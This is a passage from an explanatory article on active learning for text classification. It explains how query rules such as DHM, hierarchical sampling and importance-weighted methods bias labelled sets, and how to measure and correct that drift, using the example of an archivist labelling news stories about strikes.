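Dasgupta tested how many of DHM's label requests are due to its cautious cut-off. He simulated two overlapping classes with ten features, where the best linear classifier had an error rate of 5%, and used the smallest cut-off that would not rule out that classifier. DHM then requested fewer than 70 of 500 labels. After 50 requests, its error matched that of a classifier trained on about 500 random examples. Nobody could use this cut-off in practice, because calculating it requires knowing the best classifier. Even with it, active learning offered no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%, 3 points above the best classifier's.

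DHM also has to train two classifiers for every example it considers, so an archive of 100,000 stories would require 200,000 training runs. Each run has to minimise the number of mistakes exactly. For linear classifiers with many features, that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Programmers normally minimise a smoother loss instead, but DHM's proof doesn't cover this. Importance weighting is one way to extend the guarantees to other losses.

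Later work has reduced these drawbacks. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) presents a less conservative algorithm that runs on top of an ordinary supervised learner. In its tests on a wide range of datasets, methods of this kind usually beat random sampling, but the gain depended on how carefully the experimenters chose the settings. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives the first algorithm for logistic regression that provably competes with the best possible query strategy on the same data. The guarantee is loose because it allows an error of 17 times the target and holds with a probability of at least 70%. The paper also tests a simpler practical version.

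*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bounds on the disagreement coefficient, θ, for decision trees, which classify an example by testing one feature after another. If the data form a regular grid and no path tests the same feature twice, θ grows no faster than (ln n)ʰ for n examples and trees of height h. Without the grid, θ can be as large as n, in which case active learning saves no labels. Even when both conditions hold, the result is mainly of theoretical interest at ordinary dataset sizes, because the label bound for trees of height 3 contains the factor (ln n)⁸, which is about 52 million for 10,000 examples.

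This approach is even harder to apply to neural networks. A large network can fit either label for almost any new example, so for nearly every one, some pair of surviving networks will disagree. DHM has the same difficulty when a network's VC dimension exceeds the number of examples. Its cut-off is then above 1, and no two error rates can differ by that much, so DHM would request every label. Zhu adapts disagreement-based querying to networks in the NeuralCAL algorithm and bounds the number of labels it needs. But the bound still contains the disagreement coefficient, and Zhu leaves calculating it for networks to future work.

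### Random draws from a tree of clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu avoid reasoning about classifiers altogether. Their hierarchical sampling starts by arranging the unlabelled pool in a tree. The whole pool is at the top, each cluster divides into two smaller ones, and single examples are at the bottom. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one of the clusters currently in use, favouring those that are large and may contain many wrong labels.
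2. Draw an example from it at random and request its label.
3. Update the counts of positive and negative labels for every cluster in the tree that contains the example.
4. Replace a cluster with smaller ones below it if the counts show that this would reduce the error.

When the budget runs out, every member of a cluster gets that cluster's majority label. The archivist can then train any kind of classifier on the fully labelled pool.

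The method queries points at random within each cluster, so the label counts give unbiased estimates of the cluster's mix of labels. The tree is fixed before any labels are collected, so a random draw from a large cluster is also a random draw from whichever smaller cluster it falls into. The method can therefore reuse every label after a split.

The four groups on a line make a small tree. The top divides into a left half (the far-left and overlooked groups) and a right half (the mixed and far-right groups). The table shows how the error falls as the method divides them further, assuming it identifies each majority correctly.

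| Clusters in use | Share of the pool labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| Whole line | 47.5% |
| Left half, right half | 7.5% |
| Far left, overlooked, right half | 2.5% |
| Far left, overlooked, both halves of the mixed group, far right | 0% |

Forty random labels would on average put 20 in each half. The left half would contain about 18 negatives and 2 positives, the first sign of the overlooked group. The chance of missing that group is 12% with 20 draws from the left half and 0.5% with 50. If the archivist trains a single threshold on the finished pool, it will be the better one, with an error of 2.5%.

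Step 1 chooses a cluster with probability proportional to its size multiplied by an upper limit on its error. Suppose 100 draws from the far-left group have all been negative. At 95% confidence, at most about 3% of the group is positive. The group holds 45% of the pool, so its weight is about 1.3%. If 20 draws from the mixed group have split evenly, its error could be as high as 70%, which gives a weight of 3.5%. The mixed group then gets more than twice as many queries, even though it is a ninth of the size. The far-left group still gets some, in case the first 100 draws missed something.

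### What the tree guarantees

Dasgupta and Hsu prove a guarantee for the version that chooses clusters in proportion to their size. Let Q be any set of clusters in the tree that covers the pool, let |Q| be their number, and let e(Q) be the error from giving each its majority label. For any η of at least e(Q), and with the setting used in their experiments, the method labels the pool with an error of at most

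3e(Q) + η

after a number of labels proportional to |Q|/η, times a logarithmic factor. If 50 clusters somewhere in the tree would give a 2% error, the method can guarantee an error of 8% after a multiple of 2,500 labels. Nobody needs to know in advance which 50 clusters those are.

Concentrating queries on impure clusters can reduce the number of labels needed. In an idealised tree where every impure cluster splits into a pure half and another impure one, that number grows roughly like √(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for random sampling. But the method can also waste queries on clusters that no split can improve. If half the pool has 5% minority labels that further splitting would separate, and the labels in the other half are coin tosses, the method sends ten times as many queries to the second half. Dasgupta and Hsu limit this waste by showing that either the method samples the improvable clusters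 at least half as often as random sampling would, or its error is already at most about twice that of a good set of clusters, apart from sampling error.

These guarantees limit the share of the whole pool that gets a wrong label, so they are weak for rare classes. If 0.5% of the archivist's stories are about strikes, labelling every story "not a strike" gives an error of only 0.5%. Stories about doctors' strikes could also fall in a large cluster of hospital stories and receive its majority label. The final training set would then contain them with the wrong label, which may be worse than leaving them out. DHM's guarantee also concerns total error, so it is no stronger for a small group.

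Dasgupta and Hsu nevertheless found rare classes quickly in one experiment. The data were 43,500 examples from the space shuttle in seven classes, the smallest with about six examples (0.014%). Random sampling needed more than 8,000 queries on average to find at least one example of every class, and hierarchical sampling needed 880. The rare classes must have been reasonably easy to separate from the rest in the tree, and the archivist can't assume that doctors' strikes would be too.

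On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the tree contained 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for about 12% of the images. The method found an equally accurate set of clusters with 400 labels. A classifier trained on the result was more accurate than one trained on the same number of random examples, and it did better than uncertainty sampling until about 2,000 labels. By then the method had settled the easy clusters, and most of its remaining queries went to digits that look alike, such as 3, 5 and 8. Uncertainty sampling later appeared to do slightly better than training on all the correct labels, which Dasgupta and Hsu attributed to "fortunate sampling bias".

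Text was harder to cluster. Plain word counts gave poor trees on four pairs of online discussion groups. Weighting the words or describing each post by its topics gave better trees, and hierarchical sampling then beat random sampling on all four pairs. The embeddings of a modern language model would probably give the archivist an even better tree. Because the method chooses queries without using the classifier, the finished labels can train a neural network as easily as a logistic regression. But Dasgupta wrote in his later survey that there was still no clean account of when the method beats random sampling, or by how much.

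### Overlapping neighbourhoods

According to *Active learning using region-based sampling* (Dasgupta and Freund, 2023), hierarchical sampling handles noisy labels poorly. A cluster with equal numbers of positive and negative labels might contain two distinct groups, in which case more queries would help. But every example in the cluster might instead be equally likely to be labeled positive or negative, in which case more queries would be wasted.

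Dasgupta and Freund distinguish the two cases with overlapping neighbourhoods. Their method draws random labels from the largest neighbourhoods and marks each neighbourhood as mostly positive, mostly negative or neither. An example that lies in both a mostly positive and a mostly negative neighbourhood is a "known unknown", and the method queries smaller neighbourhoods around it. A story about a nurses' union might be close both to stories about labour disputes, which are mostly about strikes, and to hospital news, which mostly isn't. Where labels are as random as coin tosses, no neighbourhood is marked mostly positive or mostly negative, so the method doesn't make these focused queries there.

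The method can still miss a small group inside a neighbourhood where a large majority of examples have the opposite label. It therefore pairs each focused query with a random one from the whole pool, so about half its budget goes to random sampling. The proof makes no assumption about how smoothly labels change from one example to the next, but it requires many labels. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, a 5% chance of failure and a requirement to detect any neighbourhood where at least 75% of labels agree, it requires at least 8,700 labels per neighbourhood, although overlapping neighbourhoods can share them. An archivist with a budget of 1,000 labels could copy the design, including the random half, but the theorem wouldn't apply.

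## Weighting the labels to undo the bias

DHM and hierarchical sampling control which examples enter the training set. An archivist can instead let the classifier choose some stories with higher probability than others, record each story's query probability, and correct for the imbalance during training with importance weights. These make a labelled story count for more if its query probability was low.

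### Dividing by the query probability

In the earlier example of classifiers A and B, hard examples made up 10% of the population but half of the labelled set, so training preferred the worse classifier, B. Weighting each easy example by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each hard one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 undoes this bias.

| Classifier | Error on easy examples | Error on hard examples | Plain average on the labelled set | Weighted average | Risk |
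|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

An annotator seldom knows which examples are easy, but the query probabilities are enough. Suppose a rule draws one example from a pool of N and picks example i with probability qᵢ. Let Lᵢ be the loss on that example of some classifier fixed in advance. The plain loss has an expected value of Σ qᵢLᵢ, which leans towards whatever the rule favours. Dividing each loss by Nqᵢ changes the expected value to

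Σ qᵢ · Lᵢ/(Nqᵢ) = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ,

which is the average loss over the whole pool. The probabilities cancel however uneven they are, provided that none of them is zero. A rule that always takes the top-ranked example gives it a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0, so weighting only works with a rule that leaves something to chance.

### Importance weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a complete method on this idea. Their method, IWAL, takes examples from a stream:

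1. Receive an unlabelled example.
2. Calculate its query probability p from the example itself and the labels seen so far.
3. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability p.
4. On heads, request the label and store the example with the weight 1/p. On tails, skip the example.
5. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples, and return to step 1.

If p is 0.25 for a certain kind of example, IWAL labels one in four such examples on average and gives each labelled one a weight of four.

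IWAL is consistent as long as p never falls below a fixed minimum, p_min, that is greater than zero. The weighted loss then converges to the risk for every classifier in the class, even if all of them make mistakes. In the worst case, IWAL needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training on random examples, which is 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1.

Beygelzimer and colleagues get a much better guarantee by tying the query probability to disagreement. They keep every classifier whose weighted loss so far is within a cut-off Δ of the lowest, scale all losses to lie between 0 and 1, and set

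p = max [L(y, f(x)) − L(y, g(x))],

where the maximum is over all pairs of surviving classifiers f and g and both possible labels y. Suppose that, if a story is about a strike, one surviving classifier has a loss of 0.7 on it and another has a loss of 0.1. If no other pair or label gives a wider gap, the query probability is 0.6 and the weight is 1.67. If all the survivors would have the same loss whichever label came back, p is zero and IWAL skips the story. Skipping it does no harm, because its label couldn't help to choose between them.

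DHM follows similar reasoning, but IWAL's guarantees also cover smoother losses such as the logistic loss.

Setting p this way also limits how much any one example can influence the comparison between classifiers. When IWAL compares two surviving classifiers, each labelled example contributes the difference between their losses, divided by p. Since p is at least as large as that difference, the contribution never exceeds 1. For example, an example can have a weight of 100 only if the survivors' losses on it differ by at most 0.01.

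With this rule the proof no longer needs a fixed lower limit on p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best classifier always survives, and after t examples the risk of IWAL's choice is within about 2Δ of the best, where

Δ = √((8/t) · ln(t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

and |H| is the number of classifiers still in the running. A learner that labelled all t examples would have a guarantee of the same order. For small projects the guarantee is empty. With 1,000 classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, 2Δ is about 1 after 1,000 examples, and no two losses can differ by more than that anyway. After 100,000 examples it is about 0.11.

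The bound on the expected number of labels requested among t examples has two terms, one proportional to the best achievable loss times t and one that grows like √t. Both are multiplied by a version of the disagreement coefficient and by a factor that depends on the loss function. This factor compares how much a change in prediction changes the loss under one label and under the other. It is 1 for the 0-or-1 loss and finite for the logistic loss with bounded scores. It is infinite for the hinge loss used in support vector machines, so the bound doesn't limit the number of labels for that loss.

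### How many labels it saved

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested IWAL on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. A linear classifier trained with IWAL performed about as well as one trained on all 2,000 labels, but used fewer than a third of them. The researchers replaced the theoretical cut-off with smaller ones, including 1/√t, which is about 0.03 after 1,000 examples.

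They also tested a simpler version that works with any kind of classifier. It labels the first tenth of the data, trains ten decision trees on different resamplings of those labels, and sets

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × (the largest gap between two trees' losses).

With the 0-or-1 loss, p is 0.1 when all ten trees agree and 1 when any of them disagree. If all ten trees rejected a story about a doctors' strike, it would still have a one in ten chance of being labelled, and if labelled it would count ten times. On the digits, this version matched training on all the labels while using 65.6% of them. The longer version of Beygelzimer and colleagues' paper adds five standard benchmark datasets.

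| Dataset | Share of labels requested | Error with IWAL | Error with every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

The large improvement on Pima amounts to about seven of 230 test examples, so it could be luck. The table also compares IWAL with a learner that had every label. A learner with the same number of randomly chosen labels might have come close too, but the table doesn't include one. Because the ten trees never retrained, new labels couldn't influence later queries, so the experiment tests the weights but hardly tests the feedback that makes a labelled set drift.

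*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) bounds the expected gap between the risk of IWAL's final classifier and its weighted training loss. The analysis treats each training example as one of a pair, chosen by a fair coin flip. The bound depends on how much the final classifier's loss reveals about the coin flips, rather than on the number of classifiers in the class. The loss reveals more when the learner memorises its examples. The bound is still proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is the lower limit on the query probability, so halving p_min doubles the bound if the information terms stay the same.

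### Weights for a pool

The archivist has a pool rather than a stream, and each label request removes a story from it, so the simple weights no longer work. Each draw can only come from the stories not yet labelled, and its weighted loss estimates only what those stories contribute to the average. The simple weights therefore leave out more as the archivist labels more of the pool. If the archivist labelled an entire pool of 100 stories in random order, the simple weights would put the average loss at about half its true value, even though every label was known.

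Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding the missing part back. Let M be the number of labels, let qₘ be the query probability of the example picked at draw m, and let Lₘ be the loss on it. Each draw gives the estimate

aₘ = Lₘ/(Nqₘ) + (1/N)(L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁).

The first term estimates the contribution of the examples still in the pool just before the draw, and the second adds the known losses of those already labelled. Each aₘ is therefore an unbiased estimate. The average of all M estimates is PURE, the plain unbiased risk estimator.

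PURE has an odd side effect, which is that earlier labels count for more because their losses reappear in every later term. With 100 stories and ten random draws, the first label gets a weight of 1.09 and the last a weight of 0.91, although nothing distinguishes them except their order. LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, combines the same terms in different proportions to remove this effect. It is the weighted average (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with weights

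vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

For the first of ten draws from a pool of 100, the fraction (N − M)/(N − m) is 90/99. A story with a query probability of 0.05, five times the rate of random sampling, gets a weight of 1 + (90/99)(1/(100 × 0.05) − 1) = 0.27. A story with a query probability of 0.002 gets a weight of 1 + (90/99)(1/(100 × 0.002) − 1) = 4.64.

| Query probability at the first draw | Simple weight | PURE weight | LURE weight |
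|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 (random sampling) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 5.00 | 5.09 | 4.64 |

The LURE weights all equal 1 if every draw is random or if the archivist labels the whole pool. Farquhar and colleagues prove that both estimators are unbiased and converge to the risk, and that LURE varies less than PURE under a mild condition on the query probabilities. They recommend always using LURE.

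Ganti and Gray's earlier method avoided the problem by returning labelled examples to the pool, so that the rule could draw them again. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes the learner retrain on duplicates.

### Groups that the rule never queries

None of these weights can restore a group whose query probability is zero. Let I be the set of examples that the rule can never pick. They never appear among the Lₘ, so the expected value of PURE and of LURE is

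r − E[(1/N) Σ Lₙ], summed over the examples n in I,

where r is the risk. The group's whole contribution is missing from the estimate. Suppose that 1% of the archive consists of stories about doctors' strikes, that the classifier gets all of them wrong, and that it gets 4% of everything else wrong. The risk is 4.96%, but if the rule never picks those stories, the weighted estimate averages 3.96%. Training on it gives the classifier no reason to correct the mistake.

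Weighting therefore can't help uncertainty sampling in Dasgupta's four groups on a line, where every query falls in the mixed group. It can help if the rule is random. Suppose each query has a 10% chance of being drawn at random from a large pool and is otherwise drawn uniformly from the mixed group. An example in the overlooked group is then a tenth as likely to be picked as under random sampling, so its weight is 10. An example in the mixed group is 18.1 times as likely to be picked, so its weight is about 0.055.

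In 1,000 queries, about five labels come from the overlooked group and about 905 from the mixed group. The worse threshold misclassifies the five, for a weighted total of 50. The better threshold misclassifies half of the 905, for a weighted total of 25, so training now picks it. Without weights, training picked it only when more than 95% of the queries were chosen at random.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every example some chance of being chosen. One is to mix random draws into an existing rule. If the rule otherwise takes the single top-ranked example, though, the classifier learns almost entirely from the random draws. For example, with 100,000 stories, 1,000 labels and a 10% random share, each of the 100 or so random stories gets a weight of about 10, and each of the 900 or so top-ranked stories gets a weight of 0.01 or less.

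The other way is to make the query probability proportional to e^(T × score), where a larger T makes the rule more selective. This spreads the probability over many doubtful stories instead of one, but a story that the classifier is confidently wrong about can have almost no chance of being picked. If the score is entropy in bits and T is 10, a story about a doctors' strike that the classifier gives a 2% probability is about 5,400 times less likely to be picked than a story at 50%. If the rule did pick it, its simple weight would be 5,400 times as large.

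### When a few labels carry most of the weight

Large weights make an estimate unstable even when it is unbiased. In the four-group calculation, training picks the better threshold only if at least three labels come from the overlooked group. The expected number is five, but about one run in eight would have two or fewer and so pick the worse threshold.

Rarer groups make the problem much worse. Suppose an archive of 100,000 stories has 100 about doctors' strikes, the classifier gets them all wrong, and the rule picks each one a tenth as often as random sampling would. On average, 1,000 queries will include 0.1 of these stories. About nine runs in ten include none, so the group seems to add nothing to the risk. Most of the remaining runs include one, and its weight of about 10 makes the group seem to add 1%, when it really adds 0.1%. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but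 the archivist does only one run.

Weights can also make an estimate more stable than the plain average. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the query probability is proportional to the loss, PURE and LURE both equal the average loss over the pool exactly, after any number of draws. High losses then get low weights, and the two balance. Nobody can follow this rule, because the losses depend on unknown labels, but a query rule that tends to find the model's mistakes comes closer to it. Uncertainty sampling does the opposite for a missed cluster, whose members have high losses and low query probabilities. The largest weights then fall on the largest losses, so the estimate is least stable for the group that the archivist is missing.

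### Better lines, slightly worse networks

Removing the bias from the estimate doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights on models with fixed parameters. The plain average overestimated the risk because the query rules favoured hard examples, while the weighted estimates, PURE and LURE, were right on average. The researchers then trained new models with and without the weights.

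Weighting the labels improved linear regression on curved toy data. A straight line can't follow a curve, so where it falls depends on which points are labelled, and the query rule had picked too many unusual points. With the weights, a small number of labels gave nearly the same line as labelling the whole pool.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They had made the classes unbalanced and some labels wrong, which made the selection bias more distorting. Training with weights still raised the test loss by a small but significant amount and lowered the accuracy slightly more. The results were similar or slightly worse for pictures of clothing, for balanced digits and for another kind of Bayesian network. Variance in the risk estimate can't explain the result on the unbalanced digits,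 because the weighted estimates varied less than the plain average there.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting bias, which they measure as the risk minus the weighted training loss of the finished model. This bias is usually positive, while the bias from choosing hard examples is usually negative because it makes the loss look too high. Suppose a network's risk is 10%, overfitting lowers its training loss to 6%, and a surplus of hard examples raises it back to 10%. Correcting only for the surplus would leave the training loss 4 points too low.

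Farquhar and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. In linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias. In the network trained on digits, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign. On the clothing pictures, overfitting bias was much larger, so removing the selection bias made little difference. They conclude that choosing hard examples can act as regularisation, which is anything that makes a model less likely to fit its training data too closely.

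This explanation is incomplete because two biases that cancel in the loss of one finished model may still push training towards a different model. Training compares models with one another, so a bias that changes every model's estimated loss by the same amount doesn't affect which one is chosen. This is why DHM's wrongly inferred labels didn't affect the choice.

### A test that gave the wrong answer

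Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the explanation on depth uncertainty networks, which overfit less. Such a network averages the predictions of shallow and deep versions of itself, and favours the shallow ones when labels are scarce. If overfitting spoils the correction in other networks, the weights should help in these.

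Across nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, LURE removed the selection bias from the risk estimates but made almost no difference to the test loss of the trained networks. This result counts against Farquhar and colleagues only if selection bias exceeded overfitting bias in these networks. Murray and colleagues report that it did on at least some datasets, but they state the reverse elsewhere in their paper.

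Murray and colleagues propose another explanation, based on the usual split of a model's expected error into squared bias plus variance. Variance is how much the trained model would change with a different training set, and overfitting is a form of it. Variance always adds to the error and can't cancel a bias. The weights reduce the bias but increase the variance, so a flexible network may gain nothing overall. A straight line has so few parameters that a small number of labels determine it, so the weights add little variance.

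Murray and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It is compatible with the stable risk estimates that Farquhar and colleagues found, because an estimate of one fixed model's risk can vary little while the trained model varies a lot. Murray and colleagues also point out that the linear experiment used a far more selective query rule, with T set to 10,000 rather than the 10 they used. At 10,000 the rule almost always picks the top example, which risks violating the requirement that every example have some chance of being picked. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) kept the explanation that the two biases cancel.

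There may be a simpler reason why weights do so little for large networks. A network that fits all its labelled examples almost perfectly has almost no loss on any of them, so its total loss stays low under any positive weights. Biased selection did no harm for the same reason when the class contained a classifier that made no mistakes. The network can still be wrong about groups outside its training set, but weighting the labels it has won't reveal that.

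### The Bayesian argument against weights

MacKay's view that a Bayesian learner can disregard selection bias rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about a model's parameters is in the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data under each setting of the parameters. For parameters θ, the probability of the whole labelled set is

∏ p(xₘ | earlier examples and labels) · p(yₘ | xₘ, θ).

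The first factor describes how the query rule picked each example. The rule used only the pool and the earlier labels, so the factor doesn't depend on θ and cancels when the learner applies Bayes' rule. The same labelled stories therefore support the same conclusions about θ whether the archivist drew them at random or let the classifier choose them. On this view, a weight of 4.64 would count one label as nearly five, with no evidence for the other four.

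The principle is controversial well beyond active learning. *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015), a post on the Error Statistics blog, objects that the principle blocks the direct ways some statisticians account for biased selection. The post also points out that the principle applies only given a statistical model. Farquhar and colleagues make this their main reply to MacKay, because his argument assumes a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes the data correctly.

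Choosing training examples selectively can lead a learner to the wrong answer when its model cannot fit the true relationship. Suppose y equals x² plus some noise, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner fits a line y = βx. The line that fits best over the whole range has β = 0.75. To estimate β as precisely as possible, a Bayesian learner should query the largest x available each round, because the height of the line depends most on β there. It therefore queries x = 1 every time, and its posterior for β concentrates at 1. Excluding noise, the resulting line's average squared error over the whole range is 2.7 times that of the best line. If the learner had fitted y = βx² instead, the same queries would have led to the right answer.

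*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example and studies the effect more generally. In linear models like this one, the best queries don't depend on the labels, so the learner can plan them all in advance, and even a surprising label wouldn't change them. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias gets worse as the model gets further from the truth, and milder if the model assumes noisier observations. Both patterns also appeared in a simulated experiment on people's preferences with a nonlinear model.

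MacKay's argument can be reconciled with the experiments on neural networks. A large network can represent nearly any pattern in the labels, so it is closer to being well specified than a straight line is, and therefore needs weights less. But the likelihood principle only concerns what to conclude from the labels already collected. A Bayesian archivist who has no labels from doctors' strikes still knows little about them, and a model that estimates its own uncertainty poorly won't select those examples for labeling.

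### When to weight

As a rule of thumb, according to Farquhar and colleagues, weighting during training is more useful when the model is unlikely to overfit and when the query probabilities are nearly proportional to the losses. It makes more difference when the classes are very unbalanced, because the plain average then gives too much influence to unusual examples that the rule oversampled. It matters less if the pool already differs from the data the model will be used on, since that difference will probably outweigh the selection bias.

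The advice about unbalanced classes needs care when the archivist is looking for the rare class, and so over-represents it on purpose. If 0.5% of stories are about strikes, correct weights shrink their influence back to 0.5%, and a classifier that rejects every story then scores 99.5% accuracy. The archivist can avoid this by changing the loss, for example by counting a missed strike story 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. The weights then correct for how the rule picked the stories, and the loss reflects how much each kind of mistake matters.

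Weighting is probably worth trying for a logistic regression with a dozen features and 1,000 labels. If the same classifier has one feature for each of several thousand words, it can fit nearly all of its labels, so the results for neural networks are a better guide. In either case, the archivist should record each story's query probability when it is drawn. That probability depends on a classifier that the next round replaces, so it is hard to reconstruct later. Recording it also lets the archivist test the finished classifier on a weighted sample.

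## Measuring the drift and judging whether it does harm

Recorded query probabilities show how strongly the query rule favoured each story, but not which kinds of story the labelled set now lacks. Several simple measures help identify the missing kinds during labelling. Any one of them can give a good result even when a group is missing, so the archivist should compute more than one.

### Comparing class shares

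The simplest measure compares each class's share of the labelled set, p̂ᵢ, with its share of the population, pᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence combines the differences into one number:

Σ p̂ᵢ log₂(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the labelled set's class shares from the archive's is 0 when the shares match and grows as they move apart. If strikes make up 0.5% of the archive and 40% of the labelled set, the divergence is 2.09 bits. The archivist needs a random sample of the archive to estimate the 0.5%.

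The archivist over-represents strikes on purpose, so a large divergence isn't necessarily a sign of harm. In one experiment from *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, one of four classes grew to about 80% of the labels, compared with 25% under random sampling. The divergence was only about 1 bit, yet the classifier's decisions got worse.

The result also depends on whether the archivist measures single batches or the whole labelled set. If the classes are equally common and the batches alternate between 90:10 and 10:90, each batch has a divergence of 0.53 bits and the whole set has none. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) reports a similar difference for a collection of Chinese news in five equal classes. It measures the entropy of the class shares, which is highest when the classes are balanced. With Naive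 Bayes, a simple classifier, single batches averaged 71% of the maximum entropy, but the final labelled set reached 98%.

Like Krishnan and colleagues' balance score, the divergence also ignores which groups make up each class.

### Counting the clusters reached

To look inside the classes, the archivist can divide the pool into clusters of similar stories before labelling starts, and then track

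coverage = clusters with at least one labelled story / all clusters.

The archivist should compare the number of clusters the loop has covered with the number that random selection would cover. With 200 clusters of equal size, 500 randomly chosen stories would cover about 184. A loop that has covered only 120 after 500 labels is concentrating on part of the archive. That may be reasonable if the other 80 clusters contain sports results and share prices, so the archivist should read a few stories from each of them before deciding whether the drift does harm.

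Coverage can mislead when a cluster mixes different kinds of story. If doctors' strikes share a cluster with ordinary hospital news, the whole cluster counts as reached once one story about a new ward is labelled, even if no story about a strike has been. Smaller clusters reduce this risk, but even a random sample will then miss more of them.

Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, count the queries in each group and also compare how certain the classifier is about different groups. They call a prediction certain if its certainty is at or above the median for the pool, and define a group's uncertainty bias as

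1 − P(certain | in the group) / P(certain | outside it).

Suppose a tenth of the archive is labour news, and the classifier is certain about 20% of it and 53% of everything else. Labour news then has an uncertainty bias of about 0.6, and uncertainty sampling will probably query it heavily.

A missed cluster gives the opposite result. If the classifier is certain about 95% of hospital stories and 45% of the rest, the uncertainty bias is −1.1. Phillips and colleagues designed the measure to find groups with too much uncertainty, so a negative value would normally be reassuring. But if the archivist has labelled almost no hospital stories, the classifier has little basis for its certainty. A strongly negative value with a low label count is therefore a warning sign.

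The groups don't have to be known in advance. Phillips and colleagues also formed them automatically with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They used it to find which features made the classifier certain or uncertain about each example, then clustered examples with similar explanations.

Phillips and colleagues used the measure to test how long the effects of a seed set last. The data described 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the classifier predicted who would be rearrested within two years. They drew 150 random seed sets of 400 people and continued each with 1,500 queries. Within each racial group, seed sets that started with a higher uncertainty bias tended to end with a higher one, but the starting value explained only 12% to 26% of the variation. The differences between groups were more stable, and the same ranking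 recurred across seed sets. Some of these differences may not come from sampling, because the classifier stays uncertain about a group whose outcomes are harder to predict, however many of its members are labeled.

### Telling labelled from unlabelled examples

Another check uses a second classifier, like the discriminator in discriminative active learning, but only to measure the drift. The archivist trains it to tell labelled stories from unlabelled ones and tests it on held-out stories. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random unlabelled story a higher "unlabelled" score than a random labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

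This measure doesn't require anyone to define clusters, but a small missing group barely affects it. Suppose the labelled set matches the pool except that it lacks a group making up 1% of the unlabelled stories. Even a perfect discriminator can recognise only that 1% and has to guess about the rest, so its AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

An archivist would take that for chance. Conversely, the AUC may be high simply because the labelled set contains many more strikes than the pool, as intended. The ranking is more useful than the score because, in this example, the missing group would fill the top of the list, and reading the first 50 stories would reveal it.

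### Comparing runs from different seeds

The archivist can measure how much the result depends on the seed set by running the loop twice from different seed sets and finding the share of stories that both runs select. Two random samples of 1,000 stories from an archive of 100,000 would have about ten in common. If two runs of the loop, each selecting 1,000 stories, have 600 in common, the seed set had limited influence, and the second run required only 400 extra labels.

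With more than two runs, the uniqueness score in Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, summarises the overlap. For R runs that select b examples each, it is

(number of distinct examples − b) / (b(R − 1)).

The score is 0 if all the runs select the same examples and 1 if none overlap. Three runs of 100 stories with 180 distinct stories between them score 0.4. (The published formula has an intersection sign where the definition needs a union.)

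High overlap between runs shows that the loop is stable, but every run may be making the same mistake. In Dasgupta's example of four groups on a line, if the pool has 500 examples in the mixed group, two runs of 500 queries each can select nearly the same examples and both miss the overlooked group. Low overlap can be harmless, for example if the runs pick different versions of the same news story.

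### A better total with a whole group wrong

Overall performance, the measure people watch most closely, can improve while the classifier stops finding one group. Suppose doctors' strikes make up a tenth of all strike stories. If recall rises from 60% to 95% on other strikes and falls from 20% to zero on doctors' strikes, overall recall rises from 56% to 85.5%.

In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018), Mussmann and Liang constructed a case in which a classifier that loses a group has a lower total error than one trained on all the data. Their examples have two features and fall into four clusters, two from each class, containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the population. No straight line classifies all four correctly. Four lines each misclassify a different cluster, for total errors of just over 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a small adjustment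 to any of these lines increases its error.

Logistic regression trained on a large random sample converges to a different line, with an error of 18%. Mussmann and Liang started uncertainty sampling from two labelled examples, one per class, and which of the four lines it reached depended on those examples. The best runs reduced the error from 18% to about 10%, although they misclassified the smallest cluster. The other runs did worse than random sampling.

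### Why a biased sample can beat the full dataset

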